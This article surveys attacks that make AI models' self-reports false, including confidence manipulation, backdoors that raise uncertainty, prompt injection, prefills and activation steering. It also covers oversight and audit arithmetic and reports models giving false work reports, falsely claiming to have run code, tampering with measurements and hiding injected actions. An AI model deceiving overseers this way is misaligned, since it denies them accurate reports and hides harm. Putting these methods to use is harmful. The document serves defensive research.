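# Attacks on what AI models say about themselves

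## What is a model's self-report, and how can it be attacked?

A self-report is any statement that an AI model makes about itself. Chatbots and other systems built on large language models often state that they are fairly sure of an answer, that they declined a request because it broke a rule, or that they ran the tests and everything passed. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses the term for statements, true or false, about a model's own nature, inner workings or behaviour. An attack on a self-report is an intervention meant to make the report false or uninformative, whether or not the model's answers and actions also change.

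A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. It writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next and picking among the likely ones. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while people use it. From these weights and the text so far, the model computes temporary numbers called activations. It produces self-reports the same way it produces any other text. When asked why it gave an answer, a model writes tokens that its training makes likely after such a question, and these may or may not depend on the activations that produced the answer.

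### What models report about themselves

The simplest self-report is a number. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, work with answers such as "A, 80%", where A is the answer and 80% is the model's stated certainty, or verbal confidence. Verbal confidence comes only from the model's text and can differ from the probabilities the model computes internally. It is well calibrated if answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

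Models also give reasons for what they do. For example, a model that refuses a request may call it harmful, cite its guidelines, or say it is unable to help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that models differ considerably in which reason they give, and that three older models mostly gave none.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought counts as a self-report because people read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. However, they often don't see the original reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the raw reasoning, a provider's summary of it, and the explanation shown in an interface. Summarising can remove hedges and changes of mind, or make the reasoning seem more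 coherent than it was.

Claims about inner states are harder to check. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tells Anthropic's Claude models that someone may have inserted a "thought" into their processing and asks whether they notice one. An answer such as "I don't detect any injected thought" is a claim about an inner state.

Claims about habits describe what a model tends to do. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose between products on behalf of invented characters, such as a washing machine buyer with fixed views on noise and price. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight each attribute carried. The training examples never stated the preferences, so the models could not simply recite them.

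The last kind of self-report is an agent's account of its work. An agent is a model that uses software tools to do things like read files, run commands or send emails, and considers each result before its next step. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out that a coding agent leaves behind a plan, a log of its tool calls and a closing message to the user. The agent writes the plan and the message, while the surrounding software records the log. The developer typically reads the message.

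### True, faithful and useful

A self-report is true if it matches the facts. Atkinson and colleagues could test this directly for reports about habits by estimating a model's preferences from its choices, then measuring how well these correlated with its stated preferences.

A model's report about itself can be true without depending on the facts it describes. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because training taught it to write that sentence and not because it inspected its own architecture. Lindsey calls a report grounded if it would change when the internal state it describes changed. For explanations and chains of thought, the corresponding property is faithfulness, the degree to which the text reflects what produced the answer, though Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it merely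 matches behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that faithfulness differs from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

Researchers can't directly read the computation behind a model's answer, so they rely on proxies. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a second model the first model's answer and chain of thought, then has it predict how the first model would answer a slightly altered question. The reasoning counts as more faithful if it helps the second model make that prediction.

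How useful a chain of thought is depends on who reads it. Monitorability is how well a reader can infer a given property of the model's behaviour from the chain of thought. The same paper measures it by changing a model's answer through some intervention and testing whether a monitor that sees only the chain of thought can detect the influence.

Li and colleagues argue that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. In one of their cases, a model used a faulty technical argument to claim that a program had a memory flaw. A jury of three other models unanimously accepted the argument, although the code, reasoning and reference answer they were given contained everything they needed to reject it. Human experts did not accept it. In another study, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a misleading hint had changed, but a rule that looked only at the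 final answers did equally well. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning helped it or whether the reasoning was faithful.

### Separating the report from the action

Most research on attacking AI systems is about whether an attacker can make the model do something wrong. Whether an attacker can make the model's self-report false is a separate question, because either the action or the model's account of it can be wrong when the other is right. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest morning train.

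| | Report sound | Report corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Action sound** | The assistant books the cheapest train and gives the correct fare. | It books the cheapest train but tells the user that the booking failed, so the user pays for a second ticket. |
| **Action corrupted** | Text planted on a travel site makes it book an overpriced ticket, and it reports the seller and price accurately. | It books the overpriced ticket and reports that this was the cheapest fare. |

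Attacks on self-reports aim at the right-hand column. The lower-left cell is an ordinary attack, which is harmful, but the user can still notice it and cancel. The upper-right cell is easy to overlook because a test that checks only whether the task succeeded will pass it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents that nobody has attacked, which can report accurately on unfinished tasks and inaccurately on successful ones.

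A model's self-report can mislead its reader without saying anything false. It can leave out the one action that mattered, or give 90% confidence for every answer, right or wrong. Omission alone is weak evidence of an attack, because any summary leaves things out. In the developer sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the closing message mentioned only about one action in eleven. An attacker would influence which things are left out.

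### False reports without an attacker

Models misdescribe themselves even when no one is attacking them. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it, its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way to do. They explain that the model was imitating the many accounts by human writers in its training data. In ordinary coding work, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 agent reports.

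Some of these errors are honest, in that the model has no better information to give, but others are less so. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model, Qwen3.6-27B, that falsely said it had executed some code and stood by the claim when the user asked. After further training, the same model correctly identified the false claim when it answered in a separate role as an observer of the assistant. The paper suggests that such failures likely occur because standard training rewards models for accurate statements about the outside world but not about themselves.

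Training can also reward false reports unintentionally. Yang and colleagues describe how the assistant in the SALMON project learned to add remarks calling its own answers helpful or perfect, until the developers added a principle against judging its own performance. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns reinforcement learning at OpenAI in which automated graders could see the model's chain of thought. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. If graders favour reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to produce it. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the training had not damaged monitorability.

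An attack on a self-report is an intervention meant to falsify it. The user cannot tell from the report whether an attack occurred, since the same false sentence may appear without one. Experiments therefore need to compare the attacked agent with the same agent left alone. Finding false claims in a third of the attacked agent's reports shows very little unless the agent does better without the attack.

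### Where an attacker can intervene

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers on generative AI by what they control: the queries, the resources a model reads, the training data or the model itself. Classifying attacks on self-reports requires a somewhat finer division, which adds the activations and the record of the conversation. The attacker's role also matters. An outsider can only send text to the system or leave text where the system will find it. A fine-tuner adapts an existing model, a supplier provides models or data to others, and a developer builds and runs the finished product.

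| Point of access | What the attacker changes | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | The question, or the instructions and examples around it | Outsiders for the question; developers for the rest |
| Material the model reads | Web pages, emails, files | Outsiders |
| Training data or weights | What the model has learned | Fine-tuners, suppliers, developers; outsiders through public data |
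| Internal activations | The numbers computed as the model runs | Developers, and anyone running a model with downloadable weights |
| Conversation record | Earlier replies, reasoning, or the start of a new reply | Developers; users where the service allows it |

How many answers an attack affects depends on which part of the prompt it changes. Obadinma and Zhu attacked the user's question, the worked example that shows the model how to state its confidence, and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer places before each conversation. An altered question affects one answer, while words added to a system prompt can affect the stated confidence on every question that follows, including those from users who have done nothing unusual.

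Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker needs neither an account nor direct access to the model. Prompt injection topped the August 2026 risk list of OWASP, a software security nonprofit, for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents remain relatively few.

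Attacks through training last longer. Fine-tuning changes how an existing model behaves by training it further, usually on a small and specific dataset. Often the fine-tuner leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that others can attach or remove. A malicious fine-tuner or supplier can use either method to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. A backdoored model could describe itself accurately during testing but falsely when the trigger appears. According to NIST, some backdoors survive later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

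Outsiders can also tamper with training, because developers collect much of their data from the web. NIST describes how an attacker might buy an expired domain that a dataset still points to and replace the content hosted there. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that such an attacker needs to know what data the model might use, but nothing about the model's internals. Attacks can also combine points of access. For example, a supplier could plant the backdoor, and an outsider could put the trigger in an email months later.

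Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. To steer towards a concept, a researcher records the activations the concept produces, subtracts the activations a neutral text produces, and adds the difference during an unrelated task. Lindsey calls this concept injection when the purpose is to ask the model what it notices. The visible text stays the same, so *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) can rule out the possibility that the model learned of the change by reading its input. Steering requires control over the running model, which an ordinary user of a commercial service does not have, so steering experiments are better evidence about what a self-report depends on than about what a typical attacker would do.

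The conversation record is easier to attack than it may appear. A chat model generally has no separate memory of what it said a minute ago. The software sends back the earlier text with each new message, so anyone who controls that text can change what the model appears to have said. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefill models' replies and then ask the models whether they meant what they said. Other researchers have edited the chain of thought or, in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), the answer itself.

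An attacker can mislead even a model that reports on itself sensibly by editing the transcript of its earlier replies. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At a low setting, Gemini answered correctly, citing the consistency of its recent replies. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection because a causal chain connects the setting to the report. Lindsey's stricter criteria exclude conclusions that a model draws from its own earlier output. Under either definition, Gemini based its estimate on the transcript, so anyone able to replace those replies with erratic ones could probably have changed the estimate without changing the temperature.

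## Why might a false self-report harm oversight more than a wrong output?

People who supervise AI agents can rarely check everything the agents do. They have to choose where to look, and the agents' own reports are among the things they go by. A wrong output causes whatever damage it causes, but a false report can also stop anyone from looking for the damage. The argument that the false report may be worse has four premises:

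1. Overseers use self-reports to decide what to check.
2. An attacker can change the reports separately from the actions.
3. Overseers have no other evidence that would expose the change.
4. One corrupted channel of reports hides many kinds of failure.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, and a model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each one. The system then carries out a sequence whose forecast video would look good to people.

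Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show a picture of it. The predictor would correctly forecast that the camera will show a diamond, and people would approve the plan. To make that forecast, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that the plan involves tampering with the camera. This latent knowledge affects the forecast but doesn't appear in it. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would be enough against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. They would rather ask the model whether the diamond is still there.

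Getting a true answer is difficult. Developers could add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on simple cases where people know what happened. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They agree whenever people can tell what happened and disagree when the video fools people, which is when the answer matters. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case.

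In this scenario, nobody attacks the reporter, and any false answers it gives are an accident of training. The questions are also about the outside world, which Christiano and colleagues chose because such facts are fairly straightforward, whereas a self-report is about the model. The argument therefore applies to self-reports only where the model has accurate information about itself. An agent usually has this for its recent actions, because the text it reads includes a record of them, but it may not have it for the reasons behind an answer.

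Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) based an experiment on the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering is when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. For example, a coding model might force its tests to pass instead of completing the task. In one of the paper's four datasets, short programs place a diamond in a simulated vault, and other lines of code act for a robber and a protector. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, all three measurements look right although the diamond is gone. The robber might, for instance, leave an equally hard rock while other code rigs the remaining two checks. In the harder part of the training data, the diamond was gone in a fifth of the cases where all three measurements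 looked right.

The method that did best on most of the datasets looks for traces of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell clean programs from programs whose measurements disagreed. They then tested whether it could spot tampering when all the measurements agreed. The probe beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets. No method beat them on the fourth, which included incorrect programs that passed all their tests. The experiments did not include any attempts to evade the detector.

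When the attacker is an outsider, signs of attempted tampering don't show whether the attack succeeded or the AI system fended it off, a limitation described in a companion post also titled *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*.

### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that people rely on agents to tell them when to look. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The agent often decides what counts as risky. An Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool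 calls for simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% for complex tasks.

People also ask agents to vouch for their own work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people evaluated agents' code that contained silent defects. In 23 of 71 cases, people's checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its solution without saying what to look for. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that an overseer model could also be misled, treating an audit as complete because the agent confidently stated that it had verified every criterion. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses self-reports as the warning signal, giving models tools to report their own misbehaviour to human or AI monitors.

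Experiments also support the premise that reports can change separately from actions. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that injected instructions could make agents take an attacker's action and omit it from their final response.

Whether an overseer can detect a false report depends on what other evidence they have. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a system for verifying commercial work by AI agents, tested judge models that had only the report. It used 30 pairs of cases with the same task, fix and wording, where one piece of work was sound and the other defective. No judge cleared the sound work more often than the defective work, which the design practically guaranteed because nothing in the text distinguished the two. More usefully, the judges that refused to clear the defective work refused the sound work just as often. A developer who tested such a judge only on false reports would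 have thought it was good at catching them.

The last premise, that one corrupted channel hides many kinds of failure, is the least certain. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* shows that one channel can cover many failures, since its observer could detect when a model changed its answer to please the user, cheated on coding tasks or falsely claimed to have run code, although its training covered none of these tests. An attack that silenced such an observer could hide all of these failures at once. But an attack might also suppress reports of only one failure, and the observer's results don't show which is more likely.

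### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are harmful. The model flags 80 of the harmful tasks and mistakenly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. People check all 278 flagged tasks and correctly identify the 80 harmful ones, but they miss the 20 that the model didn't flag.

One attack might double the number of harmful tasks but leave the model's reports as reliable as before. Another might leave the model's actions unchanged but cut the flags on harmful tasks from 80 to 8.

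| | Before any attack | Attack on actions | Attack on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful tasks flagged and confirmed | 80 | 160 | 8 |
| Harmful tasks missed | 20 | 40 | 92 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 198 | 196 | 198 |
| Harmful tasks found by a 5% audit of unflagged tasks | 1 | 2 | 4.6 |

Without the audit, the company sees only the confirmed cases and the false alarms. If the attacker doubles the number of harmful tasks, confirmed cases double too, and someone will probably investigate. If the attacker suppresses the flags, confirmed cases fall by 90%, so the system looks safer even though people are missing more harmful tasks. The company would see almost the same figures if the agents had improved and only 10 tasks were harmful. The model would then flag 8 of those and about 200 harmless tasks, and people would miss 2 harmful tasks instead of 92.

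Something similar can happen without an attacker. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models audit their own unsupported inferences about users and compared the results with a separate judge's. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate of any model, 13.0%, but the judge gave it the highest, 48.7%, so anyone who chose a model by its self-reported rate would have picked the one the judge rated worst. Across all 12 models, those that reported fewer faults tended to have more, although the sample was too small to measure this precisely. The paper suggests that some models are more lenient about what they count as a fault.

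A random audit reveals the difference because it doesn't depend on the flags. Suppose people also check 5% of the unflagged tasks, or about 490. On average, they would find one harmful task before the attack on reports and 4.6 after it. If the agents had really improved, people would find about 0.1. Multiplying the number found by 20 gives an estimate of how many harmful tasks go unnoticed.

One audit gives a noisy estimate. If the company investigated whenever an audit found four or more harmful tasks, it would catch the attack on reports about two times in three, with a false alarm in fewer than 2% of normal batches. The audit also takes a lot of work, adding about 490 checks to the 206 flags that people already review after the attack. It would still leave about 87 of the 92 missed tasks undiscovered, so it is mainly useful for showing that the reports have stopped working.

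### Objections

Whether a false report is worse than a harmful action depends on how much harm people can prevent or undo once they find a case. A false report doesn't itself delete files or send money, and in the example the attack on reports adds no harmful tasks, while the attack on actions adds 100. If people can stop every harmful task they find, 40 get through in the attack on actions and 92 in the attack on reports. If they always find out too late, the totals are 200 and 100. The attack on reports does more damage only if people can prevent or undo more than about two-thirds of the harm they find. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* points out that review after an action can't prevent harm that has already happened.

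The attack on reports could also last longer. Suppose people can undo half of the harm they find. In each batch of 10,000 tasks, the attack on actions then adds the equivalent of 60 harmful tasks, and the attack on reports adds 36. But the company would see confirmed cases double during the attack on actions and could shut the agents down after one batch. It would have no such warning of the attack on reports, which would add the equivalent of 72 harmful tasks by the end of its second batch.

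Another objection is that careful overseers already discount what models say about themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* observes that most oversight methods avoid asking the model directly, and its results suggest why. The paper scores each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking the assistant follow-up questions scored 0.776 on average, and having a different, more capable model read the transcript scored 0.828. An overseer using the second method would lose little if the assistant's answers became false.

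However, an overseer who discounts reports still can't tell when they get worse. Suppose a sceptical overseer assumes that the model flags only half of the harmful tasks. Their estimate would be 160 harmful tasks before the attack on reports and 16 after it, a 90% fall. Ignoring the flags would avoid this mistake but require far more checking. With honest flags, people find 80 harmful tasks in 278 checks, whereas choosing tasks at random would take 8,000 checks to find as many. Overseers will also have more reason to rely on self-reports as those reports improve. The trained observer scored 0.907, better than the outside model. Many overseers don't have a settled policy on how much to trust an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers supervise coding agents through a changing set of ad hoc practices.

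The argument is much weaker where damage is easy to see. The companion post to *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* gives the example of AI systems running a power plant, where the worst failures, such as not generating electricity, are concrete and appear quickly. Simple measurements would catch most of these whatever the AI reported. In the worked example, if 90% of harmful tasks were discovered without the AI's reports, the attack on reports would leave about 9 undiscovered instead of 92.

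For this kind of work, the objection seems right. But much damage is harder to see. In the *Hedwig* survey, 13 of the 21 users worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern. Copying a customer database to steal it leaves the original in place, so nothing looks wrong. Outcome measurements can also be misleading. The post notes that an AI system running a power plant could hack the electricity meters, or buy electricity instead of producing it.

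An attacker could also make people miss harmful tasks by adding false alarms instead of suppressing true ones. Suppose the attacker raises the share of harmless tasks that the model flags from 2% to 20%. The model now flags 2,060 tasks, 80 of them correctly. If people only have time for the usual 278 checks and choose among the flags at random, they will find about 11 harmful tasks and miss 89. That is nearly as many as the 92 they miss when the attacker suppresses the flags.

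Even with enough time, people may stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. People might take reports of misbehaviour more seriously than requests for permission. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. False alarms would probably do less damage where software reviews the flags first. The automated check blocked 89% of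 the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on.

### When the argument holds

A simple formula expresses these conditions. Let *H* be the number of harmful tasks, *s* the share of them that the model flags, and *r* the share of flagged harm that people notice in time and prevent or undo. The remaining harm is *H*(1 − *sr*). An attack on actions raises *H*, while an attack on reports lowers *s*. If either *s* or *r* is already small, oversight based on self-reports prevents little harm, so an attacker gains little by corrupting the reports.

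The argument applies mainly to systems whose self-reports already work well. Even if reviewers can prevent all the harm they find, an attack that cuts flags by 90% is worse than one that doubles the number of harmful tasks only if the model originally flagged more than about 53% of those tasks. The reviewers also have to be good at recognising harmful tasks. If they recognised only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they would miss 89 of the 100 harmful tasks before any attack and 99 after the attack on reports.

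The attack also has to affect many reports, which an attack through an adapter or a system prompt could do. Such an attack is more dangerous than one that hides a single failure, but a random audit is more likely to detect it because more of the unflagged tasks are harmful.

Finally, a false self-report harms oversight more than a wrong output only if overseers lack independent evidence. A random audit provides such evidence only if the auditors look beyond the agent's account. If they judged the sampled tasks by reading the agent's summaries, the false reports that defeated the flags could also defeat the audit. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recommends trusting a scientific claim only after it survives tests on evidence that the agent did not control.

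## Can an attacker change a model's confidence without changing its answers?

Many systems accept every answer whose confidence is above some threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. An attacker who can change the confidence can influence which answers reviewers see, even if every answer stays the same. Researchers have changed image classifiers' confidence without changing their answers. Language models are vulnerable too, although most attacks on their stated confidence also change some of their answers.

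### Attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its confidence is usually the probability of the label it chooses. People and software treat this number much like the statement "I'm 90% sure". *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that corrupts these confidence values without changing any predicted label.

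Their attack makes tiny changes to the pixels of each image. If the classifier's label was right, the changes push the image towards the point where the classifier would switch to another label, which lowers its confidence. If the label was wrong, they push the image away from that point, which raises it. If the changes alter the label, the attack halves their size and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt alters the label, the attack leaves the image unchanged, so accuracy can't fall. The changes can also be smaller than those in an ordinary attack, which has to push the image far enough to change its label.

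Galil and El-Yaniv tested several classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One classifier, EfficientNetB0, labelled 77.67% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. To measure the damage, they averaged the error rate among accepted answers over every possible confidence threshold. This average rose from 6.9% to 30.1% when the attacker couldn't see inside the classifier and used ten other networks as stand-ins. With full access, changes of at most 0.5% of the brightness range raised it to 55.3%. A user who kept only the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence would then have received almost entirely wrong labels.

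The attacker needs to know which answers are right, or have another accurate model that can estimate this. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that don't need this knowledge. An overconfidence attack lowers a model's apparent uncertainty, so that people trust predictions they should have checked. For example, police might rely on a crowd count that is too low because of bad lighting. An underconfidence attack raises the apparent uncertainty, so that people ignore good predictions or waste time rechecking them, as a doctor might with a correct outline of a tumour.

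### A triage example

Suppose a company's model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The company accepts answers above a confidence threshold, which lets through 700 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and sends the other 260 to reviewers. An attacker could lower the confidence of some right answers, raise the confidence of some wrong ones, or both. The model's accuracy is 80% in every column of the table.

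| | No attack | Right answers lose confidence | Wrong answers gain confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 700 | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 5.4% | 7.4% | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Answers sent to reviewers | 260 | 460 | 140 | 340 |
| Errors among answers sent to reviewers | 160 | 160 | 40 | 40 |

Lowering the confidence of right answers mostly makes more work for reviewers, while raising the confidence of wrong ones lets errors through. If the attacker does both, 24.2% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% if the company dropped the confidence threshold and accepted every answer.

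The share of wrong answers sent to the reviewers falls from about 62% before the attack to about 12% after it, so they could easily think the model has improved or become too cautious. Measuring accuracy across all the answers wouldn't reveal the attack. The company would have to check the accepted answers separately. A random sample of 100 accepted answers would contain about 5 errors before the attack and about 24 after it.

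An attacker can do damage without knowing which answers are right. In the extreme case, an overconfidence attack would push all 1,000 answers over the threshold, including the 200 wrong ones. An underconfidence attack would push them all below it, so reviewers would have to check every answer.

### Backdoors that change computed confidence

Language models also compute probabilities for their answers. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability of each answer letter and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each letter's probability. Higher entropy means more uncertainty. With six options, a model that gives one of them 90% and the others 2% each has an entropy of about 0.49. If all six are equally likely, the entropy is at its maximum, about 1.79.

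Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor that raises this uncertainty. When the trigger appears, the probabilities become more equal, but the training aims to keep the original answer slightly ahead. For example, the model might give its original answer 17.5% and each of the other five options 16.5%. It would still choose that answer, but anyone looking at the probabilities would think it was guessing.

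Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 questions to install a backdoor. When they inserted a short trigger text, uncertainty rose on every test question for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% of them for Yi-34B. They counted any increase as a success, so these rates measure how reliably the backdoor worked, not how much it raised uncertainty. They used accuracy to check that the answers were preserved, but accuracy can stay the same even if individual answers change. The backdoor worked less consistently on biomedical questions, a subject outside its training data, with a success rate of 57.2% for Mistral-7B.

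This attack would matter to software that reads the probabilities, but a person chatting with the model might not notice it. Obadinma and Zhu found that the correlation between Llama-3-8B's stated percentages and its computed probabilities was mostly close to zero, even before any attack.

### Attacks on verbal confidence

Obadinma and Zhu's own attacks targeted the stated percentage. To illustrate the harm, they describe a hypothetical lawyer who uses a model to find relevant past cases and reads only those the model is confident about. Someone who tampered with the database could lower the model's confidence in the relevant cases, and the lawyer would never read them.

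Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from three datasets: MedMCQA, which is based on medical entrance exams; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several unstated steps of reasoning. Obadinma and Zhu asked for confidence in four ways:

- The model gives only an answer and a percentage.
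- It reasons step by step, then gives an answer and a percentage.
- It gives a percentage for every step as well as the final answer, and software combines them.
- It answers three times with reasoning, and software takes the most common answer and the average percentage.

Some of the attacks looked for the words in a question that most affected the stated confidence, then replaced them with synonyms or misspellings. Others made random changes. The attacks kept a change only if it lowered the confidence and the new text scored at least 80% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

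The largest drop in average confidence was about 30 points, when GPT-3.5 gave a percentage for each step on StrategyQA and the attack added random typos. Most effects were much smaller. Across the two main models, replacing words with synonyms lowered average confidence by 5.8 points, and an attack that also swapped and deleted words lowered it by 7.6. That last attack reduced confidence on only 42.5% of the questions, but by an average of 17.6 points on those questions.

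Altering the system prompt could do more damage. In one test, this attack lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence on StrategyQA from 92.4% to 51.8%. But it also changed two-thirds of the answers that had been right, so it did not affect confidence alone.

### Did the answers have to change?

Throughout the study, the attacks often changed answers. The attack that swapped and deleted words changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. This is partly because Obadinma and Zhu didn't try to preserve the answers. They also wanted to know whether attacks aimed at confidence could cause mistakes, and they stopped each attack once the answer changed.

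They then repeated this attack on the questions but rejected any edit that changed the answer. Average confidence still fell by 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.0 points for GPT-3.5, compared with about 10.2 and 5.1 when answers could change. The attack therefore didn't depend on changing the answers, although its effect was modest.

Another attack, which didn't use such a rule, lowered a model's confidence while changing few of its answers. It added a natural-sounding sentence to the system prompt, and an algorithm had optimised that sentence to lower confidence across many questions. In one test, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell by 16.7 points, and 5.1% of its right answers changed. Adding random words changed almost as many, 4.7%, but lowered confidence by only 1.6 points.

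Lower confidence may be accurate even when the answer stays the same. A question full of typos or missing words is harder to understand, so a model should perhaps be less sure of its answer. Many models are also overconfident to begin with. In one test, an attack made Llama-3-70B's reports more accurate by cutting the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 30 points to 19. For GPT-4o, the gap usually grew. The drop in confidence caused by the added sentence is better evidence of a false report, because the question itself didn't change.

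Obadinma and Zhu also used a much simpler method, which was to add a remark to the question about how confident the speaker was. When the remark said the speaker was only 25% confident, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 94.5% to 32.3%, while only 3.3% of its right answers changed. When the remark expressed complete confidence and GPT-3.5 gave a percentage for each step, its average rose by 28 points to 97.4%. This is the study's clearest example of an overconfidence attack, since the main experiments only tried to lower confidence.

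These remarks are a mild form of conversational pressure, but the experiment used a single message, so it doesn't show what happens when a user keeps expressing doubt over a long conversation. The remark's position also mattered. The same 25% remark lowered GPT-3.5's average by only 2.7 points when it appeared in the system prompt. An attacker might hide such a remark in a document that the model reads, but Obadinma and Zhu didn't test this.

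### How much was there to corrupt?

The models' confidence was not very informative even before the attacks. The models rarely gave low percentages, and removing most of the words from a question changed average confidence by less than 15 points. An attacker would therefore have gained less from these models than from well-calibrated ones.

Attackers could sometimes make a model's confidence misleading without targeting it. Obadinma and Zhu also tested film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether they were positive or negative. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%, so a user watching the confidence would have had almost no warning of the new mistakes.

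The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current systems. The results also show no clear trend with model size. Under the attack that swapped and deleted words, Llama-3-70B lost about half as much confidence as Llama-3-8B, while GPT-4o lost slightly more than GPT-3.5. Better calibration may not help either. Asking for a percentage at each step made the models less overconfident, but it also made their confidence easier to lower.

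### When the developer feigns uncertainty

An organisation may also distort its own model's confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) describes how a dishonest institution could deny people a service and blame the model's uncertainty. The paper's attack, Mirage, trains a model to report low confidence for a chosen group of inputs while keeping its predictions accurate.

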